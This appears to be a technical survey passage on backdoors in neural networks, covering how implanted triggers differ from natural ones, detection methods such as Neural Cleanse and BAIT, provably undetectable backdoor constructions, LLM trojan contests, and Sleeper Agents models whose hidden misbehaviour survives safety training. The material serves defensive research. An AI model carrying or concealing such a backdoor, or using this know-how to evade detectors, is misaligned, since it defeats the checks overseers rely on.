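Attempts at repair provide the best experimental evidence that natural and implanted backdoors differ. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images and then retrains the network, can remove many implanted backdoors. Tao, Wang and colleagues found that it barely affected natural patches, and that adversarial neuron pruning gave similar results. They explain that natural triggers use features the network also needs for ordinary images. Many implanted backdoors use separate neurons,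 though Grond's does not.

Universal perturbations, natural backdoors and implanted triggers can therefore pose the same practical danger while working differently inside the network. One could test whether natural and implanted triggers work differently by removing a natural trigger's direction from the weights of a clean vision transformer, as Karayalçin and colleagues did for implanted backdoors. If the natural trigger stopped working and accuracy barely fell, natural and implanted triggers would have more in common than the pruning results suggest.

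## Telling an implanted trigger from a natural one

Clean networks contain working triggers that nobody planted, so finding a trigger does not prove that someone tampered with the model. A detector also needs a property that distinguishes implanted triggers from natural ones, and size was an early and influential candidate.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Trigger inversion reconstructs a possible trigger from a trained model and some clean images. Many later methods build on the version that Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe. They represent a trigger as a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For each class $y_t$, gradient descent solves

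$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\mathbb E_x\Big[L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,y_t\big)\Big]+\lambda|m|.$$

The first term rewards classification as $y_t$. The second penalises $|m|$, the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The search adjusts $\lambda$ so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of images.

Moving every image into an ordinary class should take a large change. Moving them into a backdoor's target class takes a change no larger than the attacker's trigger. Neural Cleanse therefore runs the search for every class and looks for an unusually small mask. If $s_i$ is the mask size for class $i$ and $\tilde s$ the median size, the anomaly score is

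$$a_i=\frac{|s_i-\tilde s|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_j|s_j-\tilde s|}.$$

The median in the denominator, unlike a standard deviation, hardly changes if one class has an extreme mask size. The constant 1.4826 puts the score on the same scale as standard deviations when the mask sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags any class that scores above 2 and has a smaller mask than the median.

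In an invented ten-class model, nine classes need masks of 55, 58, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75 and 80 pixels, and airplane needs 12. The median is 65. The distances from it are 10, 7, 5, 1, 1, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 53, with a median of 7, so the denominator is 10.4 and airplane scores 53/10.4 = 5.1. Changing only airplane's mask shows how the test can fail:

| Airplane's mask | Origin of the trigger | Score | Result |
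|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pixels | small implanted patch | 5.1 | correctly flagged |
| 38 pixels | natural pattern in a clean model | 2.6 | false alarm |
| 50 pixels | large implanted patch | 1.4 | missed |

Wang and colleagues tested four BadNets and two TrojanNN models. All six scored above 3, and the matching clean models scored below 2. In a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. The clean version of that model had no class above 2, so training on poisoned data may have made other classes easier to reach.

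The search often finds an alternative trigger instead of the attacker's. For BadNets, it recovered a patch in the same place as the original, usually a little smaller. For one TrojanNN model, the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstructed one covered about 311 and was in a different part of the image.

### False alarms and misses

When two classes look alike, a very small natural trigger can make a model mistake one for the other. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean model from TrojAI, the NIST backdoor-detection contest, in which two classes were blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small central symbol. A patch resembling one sign's symbol made the model classify the other sign as that one, and the inversion-based scanners Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported a backdoor. In a clean ImageNet model, a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing a junco's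 eyes and beak made the model mistake 78% of hummingbirds for juncos.

Natural triggers also exist between classes that look less alike. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse could find a highly successful trigger for any class of its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, whether poisoned or not. The CIFAR-10 trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane.

A scanner can avoid some false alarms by ignoring large triggers, but then it misses large implanted ones. In the contest's second round, the implanted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When ABS searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. With a limit of 900 pixels, it flagged 218 of the clean models and caught 254 of the 276 models with polygon triggers.

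The largest trigger Neural Cleanse can detect depends on the size of the masks that the other classes need. In a traffic-sign classifier with images of 32 by 32 pixels, it missed white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels. In a face-recognition model, where ordinary classes needed larger masks, it detected squares covering up to 39% of the image. An attacker can also plant several backdoors so that small masks no longer stand out. In the traffic-sign classifier, the outlier test failed once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor, although the search still recovered every trigger.

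The search is unsuited to some triggers. A fixed mask and pattern cannot reproduce a warp or a photo filter, because these change each image differently. Finding a trigger that works only on one source class requires a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, which means 1,806 searches instead of 43 for the traffic signs.

The optimiser can also fail to find a small trigger that exists. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) describes a case where Neural Cleanse changed 27,000 pixels and still fooled the model on only 28% of images, while a better search produced a trigger of 822 pixels. Differences in mask size therefore partly reflect how well each search went.

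### Comparing the trigger with real differences between classes

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, judge a trigger by its features instead of its size. They assume that a backdoor causes misclassification through features that do not belong to the target class. If the target class is an octagonal sign, a patch that imitates the sign's symbol counts as a natural trigger, while a purple polygon with the same effect counts as an implanted one.

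Their method takes a trigger that a scanner such as ABS has found, which turns class $V$ into class $T$. It splits the network at a late layer, so that $g$ computes an image's features and $h$ turns them into a class. It then finds the smallest mask $M$ over those features for which swapping the masked features between two images also swaps their classes:

$$h\big(M\odot g(x_V)+(1-M)\odot g(x_T)\big)=V,$$
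$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_V)+M\odot g(x_T)\big)=T.$$

The method requires both conditions because a trigger can work by hiding the features of $V$ as well as by adding those of $T$.

It computes one mask, $M_1$, from ordinary images of the two classes, and another, $M_2$, from images of $V$ with and without the trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum\min(M_1,M_2)>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum M_1,\sum M_2\Big).$$

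Suppose there are four features and $M_1=(1,\,0.8,\,0,\,0.2)$. A trigger with $M_2=(0.9,\,0.7,\,0,\,0)$ has an overlap of 1.6, which is 100% of the smaller mask, so it uses only real differences between the classes. A trigger with $M_2=(0.1,\,0,\,1,\,0.9)$ has an overlap of 0.3, or 15%, and looks implanted. The method also tests whether the two masks can replace each other, and accepts the trigger as natural if they can.

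The 2021 version of the work gives these counts for the contest models:

| Round and trigger | Backdoored models caught, ABS alone | With feature comparison | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With feature comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, photo filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
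| 3, photo filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, photo filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

The comparison removes most false alarms but also discards between 15% and 30% of the correct detections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 downloaded models have a backdoor. At the rates for round 2 polygons, ABS alone would catch 92 of them and flag about 3,900 clean models. With the feature comparison, it would catch 72 and flag about 340 clean models, so only about one in six flagged models would have a backdoor.

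For large triggers, the comparison catches more backdoors and raises fewer false alarms, because size separated backdoored models from clean ones poorly. In a composite attack, the trigger is a second ordinary object or person in the picture. Across 100 backdoored and 100 clean models, the comparison raised the number of composite backdoors caught from 71 to 92 and cut false alarms from 45 to 21. The supplement to *Complex Backdoor Detection* (2022) reports detection accuracies of 82.5% for WaNet and 87.5% for Input-Aware attacks on CIFAR-10 models.

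An attacker who knows how the detector works can build the trigger from features of the target class. Liu and colleagues tried this with pieces of a dog picture and "dog" as the target. The detector caught every model with a piece of 80 or 120 pixels, 80% of those with 160 pixels, and half of those with 200. They do not consider the largest piece a meaningful attack, since it already made clean models classify 70% of images as dogs. The attack still shows that the distinction between natural and implanted triggers becomes less clear when an attacker strengthens a pattern the model already used.

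### Separating ordinary features before the search

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, begin with the features that the network needs for ordinary images. Their method, BTI-DBF, learns a mask $m$ that keeps those features and leaves the rest. It then trains a generator $G$ to alter images so that the kept features stay the same while the others change as much as possible. Schematically, $G$ minimises

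$$\big\|m\odot\big(g(G(x))-g(x)\big)\big\|-\big\|(1-m)\odot\big(g(G(x))-g(x)\big)\big\|.$$

The method saves time by not trying every class as a possible target. It should also avoid some natural triggers, because those mostly use features that the network relies on for ordinary images, which the generator is discouraged from changing.

The method depends on separating the features correctly. The original version missed most BadNets and Blend networks until Xu and colleagues, a separate team that developed the neuron-noise detector BAN, added a penalty on the size of the mask. They explain that small input triggers may produce features too close to ordinary ones.

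BAN's average detection rate was 9.99% higher than BTI-DBF's, and it raised no false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 networks. This is encouraging because clean networks also have natural triggers. But CIFAR-10 has no pair of classes as similar as the contest's octagonal signs, so the test was easier in that respect.

### Moving the classes further apart

DECK, the method Tao and colleagues used to make a model classify fish as birds by shifting colour tones, can also change a model so that its natural triggers become larger. It measures their size as class distance, the size of the change needed to make the model assign most images of one class to another. For triggers that cover the whole image, this is the average squared difference between the features a separate, pretrained network computes before and after the change. By this measure, the natural triggers in a clean ImageNet model were no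 larger than most of the photo-filter triggers an attacker had implanted in other models.

To increase the distances between classes, DECK repeatedly finds a transformation that turns one class into another, then trains the model to classify the altered images correctly. For one fish picture, the distance to the bird class rose from 20 to 62, compared with 36 in a model trained on ordinary adversarial examples and 23 in one trained on universal perturbations. Across nine datasets, DECK increased the average class distance by 59.65% and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also removed all the false alarms that the leading TrojAI scanner had raised on the models tested.

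Hardening a model in this way also weakens implanted backdoors. Across six kinds of spread-out trigger, it reduced the average ASR from 99.06% to 1.94%. A buyer who hardens a suspicious model may therefore make it safer without learning whether it had a backdoor. Tao and colleagues suggest that hardening could help detection if publishers did it routinely, because a backdoor added later would create one unusually short distance that a scanner could find.

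The contest gives a rough idea of how much this might help. After many false alarms in round 2, the organisers used adversarial training in round 3 to move the classes apart. ABS could then search for triggers of up to 1,600 pixels while flagging 41% of clean models, about the same share as with a 900-pixel limit in round 2. Natural triggers remained common, however.

### When a trigger is just another feature

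Each remedy assumes something about how natural and implanted triggers differ. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, argues that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The paper is about finding poisoned examples in training data, but its argument also applies to triggers in trained models.

Classical statistical methods can identify tampered data when we know how untampered data are distributed, for instance that they follow a bell curve. Nobody has such a description of natural photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. A model trained on the result tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added to them. Much the same dataset could have arisen innocently if a photographer had taken pictures of cats wearing hats. A detector that uses only the data must classify both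 datasets the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Existing defences assume, for example, that poisoned images have separable features, that triggers are small, or that poisoned images do not help the model classify clean ones. An attacker can break each assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that is harder to break without weakening the attack, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output for the labelled class on images with feature $\phi$, when $k$ of its training images have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

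$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

One way to tell an implanted trigger from a natural one is to assume that the implanted trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in as many examples. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the implanted one first.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set and fitted a linear model of how each training image affects each prediction. An approximate search then scored the images by how strongly they support one another. After they removed the highest-scoring images and retrained, accuracy on triggered test images was between 83% and 85% in all eight experiments, up from as little as 11%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one to three percentage points.

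In the experiments with 750 poisoned images among 50,000, the procedure discarded the 5,000 highest-ranked images, at least 4,250 of which were clean. It ranks images without determining whether anyone tampered with them, and on a clean dataset it would discard examples of the strongest natural feature.

The assumption failed in one experiment with a 5% poisoning rate. Half of the data still contained so many triggered images that networks trained on it fully learned the backdoor. Adding one more triggered image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data instead of 50% raised the AUC for identifying poisoned images by the trigger's strength from 0.61 to 0.99.

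### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who controls training can do more than imitate a natural feature. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues construct backdoors that provably escape every efficient test, if certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

One construction works with any classifier but is undetectable only to testers who can query the model without reading its code. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a routine that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's answer. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

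Another construction withstands inspection of all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that computes

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random from a Gaussian distribution, keeps them fixed and learns only the weights $w_i$. A malicious trainer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ so that each $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(2\pi(z+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi z)$, this flips the sign of every term and therefore of the answer.

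To detect this, a tester would have to notice that the $g_i$ follow a regular pattern along one unknown direction. The construction assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell such vectors from ordinary random ones, a problem called continuous learning with errors. An algorithm that could do so could also be used to find short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on that being hard. However, anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract the two and obtain $k$.

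Because the backdoor is undetectable, a backdoored model can also pass for one with no adversarial examples. A general test that certified robustness would have to reject the backdoored model and accept the robust one, and so would detect the backdoor.

The backdoor needs a perturbation of roughly $d^\epsilon$, compared with roughly $\sqrt d$ for natural adversarial examples. The second figure is a geometric bound, since a random point in $d$ dimensions is very likely to be within about $\sqrt d$ of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. Trained image networks can usually be fooled by much smaller perturbations. If colour values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, a perturbation of 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 7 standard deviations, while $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55. The comparison therefore shows that the backdoor perturbation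 can be much smaller than geometry alone guarantees, but it is little evidence of whether it is smaller than the perturbations PGD finds in an ordinary network.

### How far this applies to trained models

Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction that inspection cannot detect a proof of concept. It needs a layer of random weights that stays fixed, whereas training adjusts every layer of an ordinary deep network. They left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights could survive when every layer is trained. They also think data poisoning is unlikely to produce an undetectable backdoor, since existing defences can often find traces of poisoning in a network's features.

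*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends a related construction to standard networks (ResNet-18 and vision transformers). With the trigger applied, a backdoored ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classified 93% of ships as trucks, compared with 33% for a clean network. Accuracy was 91% with the backdoor and 94% without it. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could notice that gap, so the backdoored network is not completely indistinguishable from the clean one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a backdoor that even a tester with unlimited computing power cannot detect. According to the same paper, concealing a backdoor by scrambling the network's code requires cryptographic tools that are still far too inefficient for practical use.

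*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs trigger a backdoor learned from poisoned data, if that rule reached the model only through the labels of its training examples. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and can then run the same training to obtain a copy with the same expected error rates. A rule that is too hard to learn efficiently is therefore also too hard to implant by poisoning. In Kaneko's tests on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

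The theorem does not give a defender a way to find an unknown backdoor, because it assumes a supply of inputs correctly labelled as triggered or not, and someone who has those already knows that a backdoor exists. It also does not cover attackers who write directly to the weights, choose the random numbers used in training, or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret. Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions manipulate the weights and the random numbers, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

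If detection is impossible, a buyer can still try to make the backdoor useless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure with random numbers that the trainer did not choose. Another option is to run the model on several noisy copies of each input and average its answers. This blocks any backdoor whose perturbation is much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for a larger perturbation. Adding more noise also makes the model less accurate.

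## Implanted and accidental triggers in language models

The trigger for a backdoored language model is usually a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt. A natural trigger is a string that nobody planted but that makes the model produce the same output. An optimiser can find such strings, just as it can find patches that act as triggers in clean image classifiers.

### Why text is harder to search

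PGD can change an image's colour values in small steps, but tokens are discrete, so a search for text triggers has to replace whole tokens. The search can use gradients to find promising replacements, but it has to run the model to check whether they work. A trigger's length is also weak evidence of its origin, since planted and accidental triggers can both be five tokens long.

The defender may not know what output to look for either. A defender can try every class of an image classifier, but a seven-token output from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could be any of about $3\times10^{31}$ sequences. Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted five search methods in *BAIT* to look for the trigger and the output together. The loss oscillated, and the average AUC for telling backdoored models from clean ones was about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

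Some words also lead to an output because their meaning supports it. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards judging a text positive. A defender has to exclude such words when searching for triggers, much as an image scanner has to ignore a patch that shows a real feature of the target class.

### Any working string, or the planted one

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 scored these two goals separately. Its organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each trigger was a complete prompt, and ten triggers led to each harmful output, such as a damaging computer command. Participants received the weights of the backdoored and original models, all 100 outputs, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

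Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. If $T$ is the set of ten planted triggers for an output and $S$ the set of strings a team submits for it, recall for that output is

$$R=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t\in T}\;\max_{s\in S}\;\operatorname{BLEU}(s,t).$$

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The elicitation score is the average BLEU between the planted output and the text the model generates from a submitted string.

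| Method | Recall | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Three baseline searches | 0.11–0.13 | 0.03–0.06 |
| GCG, a gradient-guided search, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG as tuned by the winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |

The winning team could produce almost every planted output, but its guesses at the triggers scored no better than random sentences. Unrelated sentences share some words by chance, so the team's recall of 0.167 doesn't mean that it found a sixth of the triggers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the track for the smaller model, write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that nobody identified the intended triggers.

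They also started searches at the planted triggers to see whether nearby strings worked better. In the final 1.4-billion-parameter model, the search did not move for about 33% of the triggers. For the rest, it found a nearby string that made the planted output more likely. A search for the most effective string will therefore usually move away from the planted one, even if it starts there.

### Whether planted triggers stand out

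A 2024 contest used backdoors that work on any question. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the training data so that a secret string at the end of a request would make the model comply. Each copy had a different string. Teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate reward model scored the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones:

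| Model | No added string | Random strings | Planted trigger | Best submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −0.5 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

(The scores for random strings come from a different set of questions.)

The planted trigger stood out most in model 1, where it scored −12.0. Six of the 12 submissions had strings that scored between −5.7 and −7.0 there, and none of those strings resembled the planted trigger. Model 4 is the exception, because the winning team's string had a stronger effect than the planted trigger despite sharing no token with it. The strength of a string's effect is therefore not enough to show which string an attacker chose.

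Unlike in 2023, one team recovered a planted trigger exactly, and another recovered all but its last character. All five models came from the same original, so the two leading teams could compare the vector that each model stores for each token. The vectors for the tokens in a model's trigger had often changed the most during training. A defender would rarely have such a set of related models to compare. The third-placed team, which did not make this comparison, came fairly close to the planted trigger's score on models 3 and 4, but its string for model 5 scored 0.3, against −7.5 for the planted trigger.

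Participants in the 2023 contest also had the original model to compare with. But the contest's 1,000 triggers were whole prompts, many of them ordinary sentences, so their words probably didn't stand out in the same way.

### Training against accidental triggers

A defender who finds strings that cause the bad behaviour can train the model to behave well on them. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code, only when a trigger was present. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training on prompts that elicited the bad behaviour without the trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could persist through adversarial training, and that it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better.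 Such a model would look safe in tests but still misbehave when the trigger appeared.

The training examples plausibly explain this. They include many strings that should not cause the bad behaviour, but they never pair the real trigger with a good answer. The model can fit them all by responding to a narrower set of strings, which makes the backdoor more exclusive in the sense that *BELT* uses for images.

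The 2023 contest gives some support for this. Its organisers used a form of adversarial training to make triggers harder for standard searches to find. In the model from the contest's practice phase, 5.5% of the planted triggers were the best string in their neighbourhood, compared with 33% in the final model. Straznickas and colleagues also found it harder to produce the planted outputs from random starting points in the final model, and think the extra adversarial training is very likely the reason.

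*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tried to repair the five models from the 2024 contest. The basic method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones. Some runs added the third-placed team's strings to the prompts as substitute triggers. The latent version also perturbed the model's internal activations at four layers to push it towards a harmful answer, and trained it to prefer the safe answer anyway. These are the reward scores with the planted trigger present:

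| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with substitutes | Latent | Latent with substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 3 | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Training on the substitutes worked reasonably well only on model 3. On model 1, the planted trigger still produced a score of −12.7 after that training, compared with 2.4 after latent training with the same substitutes. (The starting scores differ from those in the contest, so these results can safely be compared only within this experiment.) Latent training reduced general knowledge scores by less than one percentage point, but it requires a rough idea of the bad behaviour. The trigger scores cover only the planted triggers, so other strings might still bring the behaviour back.

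*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests why perturbing activations might help. It studied models with a harmless backdoor that made them continue English text in French or German. Some internal features detected the trigger, while others were involved in changing the language. Activating some selected features could switch the language without the trigger. Perturbing the activations could similarly produce the bad behaviour directly, so the defender would not need to find a string that activates the trigger detector. This separation between detecting the trigger and changing the output could also explain why some accidental strings work without resembling the planted trigger.

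### Scanning for the output

BAIT, a method by Shen and colleagues, searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. They assume that the attacker wants the same text every time. Training on that text teaches the model to continue it from its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a first token, appending it to each of a small set of ordinary prompts and following the continuation with the highest average probability across them. Unlike a normal continuation, a planted one stays the same whatever the prompt. BAIT scores each continuation by the average probability of its tokens, called the Q-score, and flags the model if any score is above 0.9.

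With only 20 prompts, the most probable token can be the wrong one. In one backdoored model, the planted sentence began "We have kidnapped". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". BAIT therefore looked one token further ahead when the choice was uncertain. After "We are", the most probable token had a probability of 0.17, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

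BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 in its main tests on openly available models, and it needs only the model's output probabilities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report that backdoored models generate the planted text with abnormally high and consistent confidence, a pattern they call "sequence lock".

BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It often settled on text with a higher Q-score than the planted output, so it needed another language model to judge which text looked suspicious. Planted outputs therefore also have natural counterparts, in text that a model continues confidently whatever the prompt.

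### Recovering triggers from memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues recover triggers by exploiting the model's memory of its training data. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and generates text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It collects strings that recur in this text.
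3. It puts each string before a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

For a candidate string $x$ and prompts $p$, the third step computes

$$L(x)=\operatorname*{mean}_{p}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

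where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The first term is low if the model processes the string almost separately from the prompt, the second if its output becomes nearly certain, and the third if its usual answer becomes unlikely. A low total marks a likely trigger.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models, but there were only 13 of them, so the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and *ICLScan*, a scanner that has to know the planted behaviour, on models with the fixed sentence:

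| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Memory-based scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | did not finish | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The recovered strings were usually close to the planted triggers, with average similarities between 0.65 and 1.0 across groups of models. Searches in the 2023 contest looked for strings that worked as triggers, and only a small minority of those had been planted. Strings recovered from a model's memory are more likely to be ones it saw in training. For language models, leaked training data may therefore separate planted triggers from accidental ones better than any measure of how well the triggers work.

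Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. The Llama models usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to fragments. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string unlike the planted trigger that more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

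The approach requires a trigger that the model can leak as text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This casts doubt on the scanner's premise, but the test used short samples and a single sampling setting, so it did not evaluate the whole method.

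An attacker could also train the model to react less visibly to its trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tried this on models that write by filling in blanks instead of working from left to right, penalising any shift in the model's first predictions when the trigger appeared. In one model, the penalty nearly destroyed the backdoor, reducing the attack success rate from 82% to 6%. Other ways of hiding the reaction may weaken the backdoor less.

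### Susceptibility to other adversarial prompts

There is little evidence on whether a backdoor makes a language model easier or harder to manipulate with unrelated prompts. The closest evidence comes from *ICLScan*, which detects backdoors using the observation that poisoned models learn a new dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt more readily than clean models do. Its low detection rates in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this difference is small or inconsistent.

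Other results are suggestive but have no clean model for comparison. In the 2024 contest, random strings lowered the safety scores of all five models, by more than three points in model 1, but they might lower a clean model's score too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could make backdoored models give harmful answers.

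Straznickas and colleagues found that, in the 2023 models, a search for one planted output went much faster if it started from the trigger for a completely different output, and sometimes needed only one to three steps. Planting 1,000 triggers may have created a region of prompts from which many planted outputs are easy to reach. Running the same searches on the original Pythia model would have shown how much of this speedup came from the backdoors.

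A proper test would fine-tune copies of one model on the same data, with and without the trigger examples, then run the same prompt search on each copy for the same computing time. It would also need to count the planted behaviour separately from other harmful answers and set aside strings that share tokens with the trigger. Otherwise, a backdoor that also responds to inputs resembling its trigger could look like a general loss of robustness.

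## Removing a backdoor by training on adversarial examples

The repair that worked best on the 2024 contest's language models perturbed their internal activations. With an image classifier, a defender can perturb the image itself. In some backdoored networks, adversarial examples resemble triggered images, so a defender who doesn't have the trigger can train on adversarial examples instead.

Fine-tuning on perturbed images of cats labelled "cat" and of trucks labelled "truck" should break the link between the trigger and the target class. This repair starts from a trained network and uses a smaller set of images, all or nearly all correctly labelled. Adversarial training on poisoned data, by contrast, can strengthen a patch trigger.

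### The progressive defence

In the simplest version, Niu and colleagues take a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. They make an untargeted adversarial example from each one and fine-tune the backdoored network on these with the true labels. They then fine-tune it on the unperturbed images to recover accuracy.

A defender may have no images known to be clean. Mu and colleagues therefore start from a random sample of the poisoned training data, and clean the network and the sample in turn. After each round of fine-tuning, they compare the class scores $a_0(x)$ from the original network with the scores $a(x)$ from the repaired one:

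$$C(x)=\frac{\langle a_0(x),a(x)\rangle}{|a_0(x)|\,|a(x)|}.$$

In a made-up example with two classes, the original network gives a cat image containing the trigger scores of 10 for airplane and 2 for cat, and the repaired network gives it 1 and 9. The similarity between the two pairs of scores is 0.30. For a cat image without the trigger, the scores are 1 and 9 before the repair and 1 and 8 after, so the similarity is almost exactly 1. Mu and colleagues keep the images with the highest similarity, at first 10% or 20% of the training set and later 70%, and repeat the process.

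Without clean data, this left BadNets with an ASR of 11.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 1.8% for four other attacks. Mu and colleagues explain that a visible trigger needs only a few poisoned images to implant a backdoor, and their filter misses some. Niu and colleagues extended the method to deal with this. Their full defence needs a sample of only 10% of the training data, which may include poisoned images:

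1. Filter the sample with SPECTRE, an existing method that removes statistical outliers.
2. Fine-tune the network on adversarial examples made from the remaining images.
3. Fine-tune it on the same images without perturbation.
4. Average the weights from all rounds so far into a "teacher" network, which also guides step 2 in the next round.
5. Remove images on which the teacher and the original network disagree, then apply SPECTRE again.
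6. Train the network away from the false labels of the removed images by raising its loss on them, with a penalty for changing the weights too much.

Steps 2 to 6 then repeat. In a sample with 500 poisoned BadNets images, comparing predictions found 455 of them, SPECTRE found 488, and the full defence found 499.

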